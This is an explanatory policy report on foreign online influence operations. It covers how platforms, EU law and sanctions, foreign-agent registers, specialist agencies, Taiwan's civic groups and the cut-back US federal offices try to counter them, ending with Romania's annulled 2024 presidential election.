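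Provenance marks may be more useful for proving that material is genuine. If a broadcaster signed all its videos, a fact-checker could quickly tell that an unsigned video with its logo was a forgery. Viewers would benefit only if platforms showed the signature and people knew to look for it.

### Rules on political advertisements

Meta generally requires political advertisers to confirm who and where they are, and it keeps their advertisements in a public archive. These measures help only if Meta recognises an advertisement as political. The operators who targeted Hungary didn't declare their advertisements as political, and the freelancers who targeted France and several African countries kept politics out of theirs.

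A complete ban on political advertising has the same weakness. TikTok has had one since 2019, and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union in October 2025, yet the undeclared advertisements in Hungary ran the following spring. Bans also make it harder for new candidates to reach voters. Checking every advertiser's identity would prevent some undeclared political advertisements, but it would burden small businesses, and operators could still hire a local person to buy advertisements for them.

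### Who checks the companies?

Companies have mixed incentives when they report on influence operations. A long list of takedowns can make a platform look vigilant or overrun, and a company can avoid embarrassing disclosures if it stops looking for operations. Meta also sells advertising to some of these networks before it catches them, although the sums it disclosed in 2026 are tiny for a company of its size.

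OpenAI's June report covered accounts that had attacked OpenAI. The company called their claims that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data "entirely false". The denial may well be right, but OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself, and readers couldn't inspect the evidence.

DiResta argues that platforms should again decide what to remove and then let outside researchers examine the data. She has an interest in this, since examining that data used to be her job, but her examples support her. The researchers sometimes, but not always, confirmed a platform's description of a network, and they often found that an alarming number of accounts had hardly any readers. Darren Linvill did something similar in 2026 when he searched his own archive for the data-centre posts.

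Sharing data can expose private information about people suspended by mistake, and it may teach operators how investigators caught them. Platforms could reduce both risks by giving vetted researchers secure access instead of publishing everything. The data should include accounts that a platform suspended and later restored, because researchers can't tell from confirmed fakes alone how often the company suspends accounts by mistake.

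## Which laws, sanctions and agencies do democracies use?

Democratic governments regulate platforms, freeze the assets of people who run influence operations, ban some state broadcasters, require agents of foreign governments to register, and fund agencies that expose campaigns. Outside the United States, most of these measures are less than ten years old, and few researchers have tried to estimate their effects. A study of the European Union's ban on two Russian broadcasters found an effect that disappeared within two weeks.

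### Duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks while protecting freedom of expression. The DSA doesn't ban disinformation itself. Independent auditors check the companies' work, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

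If a platform finds that a few hundred fake accounts can push a video into millions of feeds, it might make its software slower to recommend videos from new accounts, or hire more moderators who speak the local language. The law lets the company choose how to respond, but the Commission can decide that the company did too little.

The European Commission published guidelines on election risks in 2024. They aren't binding, but a company that ignores them has to show that its own measures are equally effective. The Commission's notice *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* describes a draft revision dated 10 November 2026, which proposes measures to deter manipulation, make recommendation software safer, adapt to generative AI and better protect candidates. The Commission took comments until 23 November.

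#### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. X had sold "verified" badges without properly checking buyers' identities, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. All three failings can help influence operators, but the Commission fined X for breaking transparency rules, not for failing to stop a campaign. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still fighting the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join the challenge.

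Other recent cases are mostly about different harms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, focuses on children's safety and addictive design in its review, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026). An inquiry into TikTok's handling of Romania's 2024 election was still open in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

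On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced that Meta had probably failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission thinks Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post these advertisements in bulk, and suggests that it verify its advertisers' identities. Russia's Doppelganger campaign also relies on fake accounts and bulk advertising, so better checks on scammers could obstruct it too.

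Meta can still contest these findings. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view, whereas Doppelganger's operators can replace a blocked link almost immediately. The DSA is therefore better suited to changing how a platform works than to stopping a particular campaign. Nobody has shown that the DSA has reduced foreign influence operations, and its effect would be hard to separate from what the companies would have done anyway.

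Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to commit certain crimes, including foreign interference. To treat a post as illegal foreign interference, a moderator needs reasonable grounds to infer that its author was working for a foreign power, and the text of a post seldom provides them.

### Sanctions on operators

When the EU sanctions someone, it freezes their assets in the EU and forbids EU citizens and companies to give them money or other economic resources. It also bans individuals from travelling to the EU. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for people involved in Russian "hybrid" activities, which include influence operations and sabotage. The regime covered 80 individuals and 20 organisations when ministers extended it to October 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid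 threats to 2027* (2026)).

On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow company behind Doppelganger, along with 24 of its staff and six pro-Kremlin commentators. The staff included caricaturists, a system administrator and Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls the company's "chief ideologue" (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 staff.

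SDA had been under separate EU sanctions over the war in Ukraine since 2023, which limits the effect of the new listing. The newer sanctions regime also allows the EU to ban transactions involving physical infrastructure such as servers. In its reasons for the listing, the EU accused the Russian Presidential Administration of funding, directing and supervising SDA's projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026).

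SDA's record since 2023 is the best available test of these sanctions, and it suggests that they haven't stopped the company's work. *Influence by Design* (2025), by the research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics, found that Meta had accepted more than 8,000 advertisements linked to SDA between July 2023 and October 2024. Meta earned about $338,000 from them, although the EU had already sanctioned SDA. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that SDA's sham news outlet RRN rebranded for a second time in December 2025 but kept its web address. SDA's group of about five such sites was publishing an average of 15 articles a week.

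EU sanctions have little effect on a caricaturist in Moscow who has no European bank account and no plans to visit the EU. They matter more to companies that might sell advertising, hosting or web addresses to the Social Design Agency (SDA), because those sales are illegal. But SDA can buy through intermediaries under false names, as Doppelganger's operators did in the United States. Sanctions have probably made SDA's purchases more complicated, but there is no public estimate of the extra cost.

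### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned companies from distributing the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The ban covers distribution by satellite and cable, through internet providers and on video platforms. It doesn't stop the outlets' journalists from doing research or interviews in the EU. The EU later extended the ban to other Russian outlets.

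#### The free-speech objection and the court's answer

The European Federation of Journalists opposed closing the outlets and argued that exposing their errors was a better answer to propaganda. Critics also objected that ministers, rather than an independent media regulator, had decided what Europeans could watch. RT France challenged the ban in the EU's General Court as a disproportionate restriction of its freedom of expression.

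The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. It found that RT France was under the Russian state's control and had supported the invasion in its coverage. It also found that the ban protected public order and security in the EU and was proportionate, partly because it was temporary and reversible. That last argument has weakened because the EU has kept renewing the ban. The court's reasoning also depended on a war and a state-controlled broadcaster, so it wouldn't necessarily justify banning a private website with similar opinions.

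Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened 29 investigations into the impartiality of RT's programmes and revoked the broadcaster's licence on 18 March 2022. Ofcom had to apply existing broadcasting rules, which gives channels some protection against a government that simply dislikes them. However, those rules cover only licensed broadcasters, and RT's website doesn't need a licence.

Bans can also provoke retaliation. After the EU banned four more outlets in May 2024, Russia blocked access to 81 European media outlets. Russians lost sources of independent news, though many could already reach little of it without a VPN.

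Sanctions on individual commentators raise the free-speech objection again. In September 2026 the EU sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, the former head of RT France, for taking part in information manipulation (Council of the EU, *Russian hybrid threats*, 2026). The EU's November sanctions list included Chay Bowes, an Irish RT correspondent whom it accuses of amplifying Storm-1516, the operation that invents scandals.

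The EEAS argues that sanctions target people and resources rather than speech. This distinction is weak when the person is accused mainly of publishing. Ministers impose the sanctions without a criminal trial, and the person can challenge them in court only afterwards. The case for sanctions is stronger when the evidence shows secret payments or instructions than when it shows only repeated pro-Russian claims.

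#### Evasion

*Censorship in Democracy* (2024), by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, used about 776,000 tweets to test whether the ban on RT and Sputnik worked, comparing users in countries with and without the ban, before and after it took effect. Posts by users who had previously interacted with the outlets became less pro-Russian, especially among those who had been most pro-Russian, but returned to their earlier slant within two weeks. Other accounts that spread Russian propaganda seem to have posted more to make up for the loss.

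The EU's ban on sanctioned Russian outlets is poorly enforced online. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried to open sanctioned Russian sites through major internet providers in six EU countries, and the providers blocked fewer than a quarter of the attempts. The outlets also use mirror sites, which carry the same material at new addresses. Under EU rules, national authorities and providers are largely responsible for working out which addresses to block.

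The ban took RT off European television, where replacing an audience is much harder than on Twitter. The tweet study couldn't measure that effect, so it doesn't show that the ban was useless.

### Registers and interference offences

Some countries require people who work for foreign governments to say so publicly. They also punish covert interference as a crime.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
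| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register | Opened in July 2025 | Opened in December 2018 | Parliament approved it in June 2024, but it had not opened by the end of 2025 |
| Who must register | People whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics, with stricter rules for Russia and Iran | People who lobby or campaign for a foreign government or a body close to it | People who agree with a foreign state to influence politics or government |
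| Maximum sentence for failing to register | 2 years, or 5 under the stricter rules | 5 years | 5 years |
| Maximum sentence for interference | 14 years | 20 years | Life |

The main difference is that Australia and Canada treat all countries alike, while Britain has stricter rules for some. In Britain, people working for most foreign governments have to register only political work, but those working for Russia or Iran have to register nearly any activity that those states direct. This puts the burden where the risk seems greatest, but it also makes choosing the countries a diplomatic decision. China was not on the stricter list when the register opened.

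A register's big advantage for prosecutors is that they need to prove only that someone had an undisclosed arrangement with a foreign power, not that the person lied or affected an election. This would suit a case like RT's alleged payments to American commentators, where the videos were legal. But commentators who believed a Belgian banker was paying them would not have known they needed to register, so the law would mainly reach the people who arranged the payments.

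Registers can cover an honest public relations firm in London, but they are of little use against fake accounts run from abroad, because an SDA employee posing as a pensioner from Leeds will not register.

Critics worry that registers can stigmatise legitimate groups, as Russia's "foreign agent" law has done to independent journalists and charities. The British, Australian and Canadian laws apply to people who act for a foreign power, whereas Russia's can apply to anyone the authorities consider to be under foreign influence. This difference is important, but it depends on courts and officials keeping to the narrower definition.

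#### What counts as interference?

Britain's National Security Act of 2023 created an offence of foreign interference with three main requirements. The person must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. Their conduct must involve coercion, another crime or a false or misleading representation, which can include lying about who they are. They must also intend a harmful effect, such as interfering with someone's political participation, or be reckless about causing one. Publishing an opinion that the Russian government likes does not meet these requirements by itself.

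Australia's offence similarly requires a link to a foreign government and conduct that is covert, deceptive or threatening. In December 2023, Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman, became the first person convicted under the law. He had organised a donation of about A$37,000 to a hospital to cultivate a federal minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. That case was not about social media, and neither was an early British charge of foreign interference, which concerned an alleged forced entry into someone's home.

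In 2024 an Australian parliamentary committee found serious flaws in the country's register and called for substantial reform. There is no good evidence that any of these registers or offences has reduced online influence operations. They seem more useful against agents who live in the country, because police can arrest them. Canada's register was too new to judge.

### Agencies that expose campaigns

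France and Sweden have set up specialist agencies. France's VIGINUM, founded in 2021, works under the prime minister's office and concentrates on finding foreign influence campaigns. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, founded in 2022, does some of the same work but puts more emphasis on preparing the public.

VIGINUM looks for four things: a link to a foreign actor, a threat to France's fundamental interests, clearly false or misleading claims, and artificial or automated spreading. A post by a French citizen who sincerely repeats a Russian claim doesn't meet these criteria. A government decree allows the agency to collect public posts automatically, but it may not use facial or voice recognition. An ethics committee oversees its work. VIGINUM can publish its findings and warn platforms or other authorities, but it can't order anyone to remove a post.

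Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency trains officials and journalists, advises municipalities and funds research. It can't remove posts, and it deals only with foreign threats, not with Swedes' own opinions. It began work as a campaign was spreading false claims that Swedish social services kidnapped Muslim children. Some of the parents who protested had real grievances against the authorities. Calling them all victims of propaganda would have made their distrust worse, so the agency needed to answer the false claims without dismissing the complaints.

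Both agencies depend on the government for money and appointments, so voters have to trust them not to protect the party in power. Sweden reduces this risk by giving its agencies considerable independence from ministers. VIGINUM publishes many of its technical findings, so outside researchers can check them.

#### Does exposure reduce activity?

The French agency VIGINUM exposed part of Doppelganger in June 2023 and the Pravda network, which it called Portal Kombat, in February 2024. Both operations continued, and in 2026 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, still described Portal Kombat as one of Russia's most prolific networks.

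However, the agencies' findings have helped others act. The EU first sanctioned the people and companies behind Doppelganger in July 2023, about six weeks after VIGINUM's report. The Swedish agency has examined "Pulse", SDA's internal news-monitoring system, and Martin notes that its editor was among the people the EU sanctioned in November 2026. The evidence shows that specialist agencies can make attribution and sanctions easier, but not that the campaigns they expose become smaller.

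### Taiwan's civic groups

Taiwan relies more on volunteers and independent organisations. Many of its citizens use the messaging app LINE, where outsiders can't see private conversations. Cofacts, a volunteer project, lets people forward a suspicious message to a chatbot, which searches a database of earlier replies. If nobody has checked the claim, volunteers write a reply with sources. The forwarded messages let researchers see rumours from private chats without anyone monitoring the chats.

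The Taiwan FactCheck Center investigates claims, while Doublethink Lab studies Chinese influence operations. Government ministries try to quickly publish short corrections that are easy to share. Civic groups are more credible to people who distrust the government because they can also criticise a ministry's correction.

Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020 forbids people to campaign, lobby or make political donations on the instructions of a hostile foreign power, with a maximum sentence of five years. In 2022 the government proposed a platform law partly modelled on the DSA, but many people feared it would lead to censorship, and the regulator shelved it.

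Volunteer fact-checking groups need steady funding and usually respond after a rumour has started to spread. People who forward messages to a fact-checker are probably more careful than average, so the corrections may miss those who most need them. Taiwan remains a major target of Chinese operations, and no study has isolated the effect of its civic groups on how much disinformation its citizens believe. The volunteer model would be hard to copy in a country where few people volunteer or trust fact-checkers.

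### The EU's deterrence playbook

In March 2026 the EEAS proposed combining these instruments in what it calls a deterrence playbook. Its premise is that influence operations are an industry with suppliers, contractors and customers. Removing posts affects only the final product, so the EEAS proposes interfering earlier, when operators are raising money, hiring people or renting servers.

| Layer | What operators need | What governments and companies can do |
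| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | Money, staff, contractors and front companies | Freeze assets, prosecute illegal financing and expose links to a state |
| Digital infrastructure | Web addresses, hosting, SIM cards, accounts and payment services | Stop suppliers from serving sanctioned clients, seize servers and close accounts |
| Content | Posts and a way to spread them | Remove illegal posts, limit artificial amplification and warn the public |

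For example, investigators might find that one hosting company serves many of an operation's imitation news sites. The EU could sanction the operator, which would force European hosting companies to drop it. Police could look for fraud in how the operator rented the servers, and platforms could block links to the sites. The operator would then have to replace several parts of its system at once.

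The playbook gives the example of SIMCARTEL, a 2025 operation in which police arrested seven people and dismantled a service that had supplied 49 million fake accounts. Influence operators also buy accounts from such services, but the EEAS doesn't say how many of these accounts, if any, had belonged to a foreign influence operation.

Two other cases suggest that suppliers and operators can recover from sanctions and police action. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a web-hosting company, for enabling Russian cyberattacks and influence operations. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that Stark had begun moving its network to other companies before the sanctions took effect and continued under a new brand. Police across Europe disrupted the infrastructure of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group, in 2025. In November 2026 the EU sanctioned the group over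 attacks on election candidates and other targets. Researchers had recently linked the group to the publication of European officials' personal data.

These cases don't refute the playbook, which argues for sustained pressure at several points. The EEAS accepts that stopping these operations completely is unrealistic and says the EU could use its existing tools more consistently. The playbook gives examples of disruption but not the figures needed to test its approach, such as how long operators take to replace a hosting company, how much they pay for the new one and how many sites stay offline.

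### The European Democracy Shield

The European Commission presented a broader plan, the European Democracy Shield, in November 2025. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU institutions and national governments can share warnings and expertise. It also includes a network of fact-checkers and a protocol for responding to serious online incidents under the Digital Services Act. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, describes its role as the "sword" that complements the shield.

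The Shield is a strategy rather than a law, and it gives the Commission no new power to remove content or punish operators. Participation in the centre is voluntary. These limits reduce the danger to free speech, but they also allow a government with little interest in the problem to do very little. There is no evidence yet that the Shield has reduced influence operations or made them more expensive.

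The deterrence playbook has a similar weakness, because national governments control many of its instruments. The EEAS can identify a hosting company that serves an influence operation, but it can't send police to seize the servers, and sanctions on the company require the agreement of every member state.

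## Why did the United States build defences and then cut them?

After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the United States set up offices to find foreign influence operations and warn the companies and officials who could act on them. Most of these offices have since closed or shrunk. The people who closed them say that contact between the government and platforms had become a way to censor Americans, especially conservatives. Donald Trump had also resented this work for years, and VOA (2025) reports that he became particularly critical after Robert Mueller's 2019 report described Russian operations intended to help him win.

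### What the government built

In 2016 the FBI rarely discussed foreign influence with social media companies. When it began to offer them information, much of it was classified, and few company employees had the clearance to read it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024). The FBI created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 and soon switched to unclassified details, such as the account names and internet addresses of known foreign operators. The companies decided for themselves whether those accounts broke their rules. In the three months before the 2020 election, the FBI held 29 meetings with 13 companies.

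That year, a video threatening American voters appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. After learning that Iranians had made it, the FBI gave a social media company technical details that the company used to find and remove the video. The FBI director and the director of national intelligence then told the public who was responsible. The Justice Department later charged two Iranians, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on them.

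The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), founded in 2018, mainly helped states protect their voting systems. It tested those systems for weaknesses, ran exercises and warned officials about foreign threats. It also tried to teach the public about disinformation, and its *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force* page advertises *Real Fake*, a graphic novel on the subject. Until mid-2022, CISA also forwarded other people's reports of false election claims to platforms, which it called "switchboarding". It usually told the platforms that it would neither reward nor punish them for their decisions, but many of the claims came from Americans.

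The State Department's Global Engagement Center countered foreign propaganda abroad, partly by funding outside organisations. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022 under the director of national intelligence, combined what the intelligence agencies knew about foreign operations.

The Election Integrity Partnership was a group of outside researchers that the Stanford Internet Observatory started in 2020. It tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to platforms.

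### The censorship objection

Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might steal and leak documents, as it had in 2016. In October the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Several platforms suppressed the story because they believed it came from a Russian operation. The laptop was genuine, and federal prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. The warning had probably helped to keep voters from seeing a story based on real documents in the last weeks of the campaign.

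Some officials also put pressure on platforms. The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes how White House staff pushed Facebook in 2021 to act against false claims about vaccines. One official, annoyed that a post was still online, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". White House spokespeople publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A company may not feel free to refuse requests from people who could help change the laws it depends on.

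Critics also objected to the government's links with outside groups. The Global Engagement Center had promoted the news-rating company NewsGuard and awarded $100,000 to another rating organisation, the Global Disinformation Index. Both organisations had rated two conservative American outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, as unreliable. The outlets sued the State Department, arguing that the ratings had reduced their advertising and readership. NewsGuard said no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American outlets.

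The Election Integrity Partnership drew similar criticism because most of the claims it studied came from Americans. By its own count, platforms labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35% of the links it reported to them. Critics saw this reporting as a way for officials to get posts taken down without making the requests themselves.

### What the records show

The Global Engagement Center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to its election work in 2020 and did not ask for anything to be removed in any of them. DiResta writes that 13 mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent. DiResta helped run the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman and one of the partnership's main critics, has made the documents public.

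These 15 tips are good evidence about the Global Engagement Center, but they don't show whether other officials pressured platforms. A company might also read a government tip as a request even if it isn't worded as one.

The FBI's records also show companies making their own decisions. In a sample from before the 2020 election, the inspector general found that one company had taken no action on the FBI's information. Another had removed some of the accounts and kept the rest because those hadn't broken its rules.

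The FBI had no written policy on sharing information about foreign influence operations with platforms until February 2024. Officials said they focused on foreign operators rather than on what people were saying, but they sometimes sent companies themes and hashtags that they expected the operators to use. Americans could use the same hashtags innocently. The new policy requires a supervisor's approval and standard wording that addresses free speech. It is also classified, so the public can't check whether it is adequate.

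The strongest evidence that officials pressured platforms involves White House objections to what Americans were saying about vaccines. Telling Facebook that an account belongs to an Iranian operator poses much less risk to Americans' speech. The evidence is therefore a good argument for strict public rules on how officials talk to platforms, but a weaker one for ending warnings about foreign accounts.

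### Murthy v. Missouri

In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, and five social media users joined the suit. The plaintiffs said the government had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress their posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge ordered much of the government to stop. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that officials, including some at the FBI, had probably coerced platforms. The Justice Department disagreed, and pointed out that the appeals court had not found the FBI's messages plainly threatening. The FBI stopped its regular meetings with companies in mid-2023 because of the lawsuit.

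In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Since they wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a particular official's pressure would soon lead a platform to restrict one of their posts. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before most of the contacts in question. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence of past harm. But the White House's contacts with platforms had become much less frequent by the time she sued, so she couldn't show that it was likely to happen again.

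The court did not decide whether officials had broken the law, or how forceful a request must be to count as coercion. In another case a month earlier, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Dissenting in the later case, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that officials had done that, according to the National Constitution Center. The Daily Signal's *Americans’ Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court* quotes his warning that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" might now succeed.

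The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. For ten years, the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten five platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts. They may still tell a platform that a post is false. The settlement doesn't cover the FBI or the White House, and the Brownstone Institute, which opposed the government's conduct, called its concessions "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends; Hageman* (2026).

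The Murthy v. Missouri settlement does not find that the government censored Americans, although the office of Sen. Eric Schmitt, the Republican who first brought the case for Missouri, said that it "concludes" this. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) quotes the settlement's statement that nobody should treat it as evidence or an admission of the plaintiffs' claims. By the time they settled, the two sides largely agreed about what had happened, so the government had little reason to contest the claims.

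### The cuts

Congress stopped funding the Global Engagement Center in late 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. Most of the other cuts came after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

| Body | What happened to it | What remained in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | FBI field offices can still investigate foreign operations |
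| CISA's election work | The administration cut about 1,000 CISA jobs and much of its help for states | Some services, such as free security reviews of public websites |
| Global Engagement Center | It lost its funding in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025 | A contractor has advertised for researchers to do similar work |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would break it up | Intelligence agencies still assess foreign operations for Congress |
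| Election Integrity Partnership | It stopped after the 2022 elections, and Stanford wound down its observatory in 2024 | Some former members, such as Graphika, still publish their own research |

Bondi's memo, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), says that closing the FBI task force would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization". It gives no example of the task force misusing its powers.

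The same memo limits criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The act requires people doing political work for foreign governments to disclose it publicly. In 2024, prosecutors used it against the two RT employees accused of secretly paying American commentators. It isn't clear that they could bring a similar case under the new policy.

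### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, American app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. FBI officials had told the inspector general that sharing intelligence with foreign-owned platforms was risky, since it might reach the government they were investigating.

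The government argued that China could collect data on TikTok's about 170 million American users and secretly change which videos they saw. It had not publicly shown that China had manipulated the app's recommendations in the United States. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on the basis of the danger to users' data. It didn't decide whether the risk of manipulation alone would have justified the law.

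Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American data and the software that recommends videos. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. The law forbids continued cooperation over the algorithm, so some members of Congress questioned whether the licence complied.

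The sale may make it harder for China to influence TikTok's recommendations from inside the company, but Chinese operators can still open fake accounts on TikTok as easily as on American-owned platforms.

### Warnings before the 2026 midterms

By 2026 many states were paying for help that CISA used to provide or finding substitutes. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security tests, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, called CISA's communications "sporadic and irregular" and wanted the agency's intelligence briefings back. In Arizona, where Iranian hackers had defaced a state election website in 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes shared information with other states and law enforcement. He described this as a "loose and often informal network", much weaker than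 the federal one (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*).

Bellows and Fontes are Democrats, as is Minnesota's secretary of state. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, was more positive, saying CISA still gave his state some help. But he acknowledged the cuts and had hired one of CISA's departing election advisers.

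CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote and more than a month later than promised. The plan covered hacking, bomb threats and other dangers, but mentioned no specific threat from Russia, China or Iran.

State officials' distrust of the federal government made cooperation even harder. In July the White House fired two Democratic members of the commission that sets standards for voting machines. The Justice Department threatened to prosecute officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on their voter rolls. Several secretaries of state told Johnson they considered the federal government the biggest threat to their elections. Officials who believe this are unlikely to report a problem to Washington or rely on its warnings.

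CNN concluded from interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Federal cooperation with companies had also weakened (DiMolfetta, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026). Some companies still warned each other, as OpenAI and Meta did about the International Burke Institute.

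#### The classified assessment

The intelligence agencies were still tracking foreign operations. In October they gave Congress a classified assessment that covered Russia's attacks on Democrats and influence efforts by China, Iran and North Korea, Matishak reports. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the Democrats who described it to reporters, said their access to intelligence had improved under Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

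Himes and Warner also wanted to be ready if Trump made false claims about foreign interference. In a July address, Trump had warned that American voting systems were vulnerable to foreign attack and said China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). Himes and Warner asked Clayton and the CIA director to be available on election day. If Trump made a similar claim then, Himes could at least say publicly that he had seen no intelligence to support it.

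### Renewed interest in exposing foreign networks

When X announced its takedown of suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, Sarah Rogers, the State Department official in charge of public diplomacy, welcomed it as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". Around the same time, she released documents that, she said, showed the Global Engagement Center had helped censor Americans. Five days later, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to support Rogers's organisation by analysing foreign propaganda and mapping networks of bots. DiResta points out that her group at Stanford used to do the same work.

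When the government publicly exposes a foreign network, outsiders can check and dispute its report, which they can't do when it privately sends a platform a list of posts. But someone has to find the network first, and the government has lost many of the people who did that. The State Department has legal room to rebuild. It settled The Daily Wire's lawsuit in April 2026 by agreeing not to fund or promote tools for suppressing or "fact-checking" Americans' speech until 2036, but it may still investigate foreign threats.

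Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The best indication of their plans is from October 2026, when senior Democrats urged social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence, false voting information and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). The request did not include a plan to restore the federal offices.

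The new majority will be able to hold hearings, demand briefings and propose more money for CISA. New laws will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even with more money, CISA would depend on the administration to hire staff and on state officials to trust it again.

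## What helps voters during an election?

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election already under way, after a little-known candidate surged on TikTok. Officials elsewhere have tried milder measures, such as warning voters about a particular operation or teaching them to recognise manipulation. Trials show some of these measures help a little, but a vague warning can make people doubt true information.

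### Romania cancels a vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was polling at about 3% two weeks before the first round, according to remarks by Romania's current president in Hodea's *Nicușor Dan* (2026). On 24 November he came first with almost 23%, having declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry, and the court then annulled the result it had confirmed. PISM (2024), a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that the decision was unanimous and came less than two days before the second round. Romanians abroad had begun voting by then.

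Georgescu called the annulment an "official coup". Elena Lasconi, his opponent in the second round, called it "illegal and amoral", according to The Express Tribune. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, called it "the only correct solution". Ciolacu had missed the second round by fewer than 3,000 votes, so a rerun gave his party another chance.

#### The declassified evidence

The domestic intelligence service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks. One Romanian TikTok user had allegedly given about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The documents also mentioned more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems but contained no evidence that anyone had altered a vote.

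There was a reasonable case that people had coordinated the accounts and broken campaign finance rules, but the case against Russia was much weaker. The foreign intelligence service described Russia's usual methods and its interest in Romania, but gave no direct evidence that Russia ran the accounts.

Later that December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the payments for one influencer campaign in the documents to the National Liberal Party, a pro-Western party that had recently been in government. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party denied meaning to help him. PISM reports that the party had also considered the annulment necessary.

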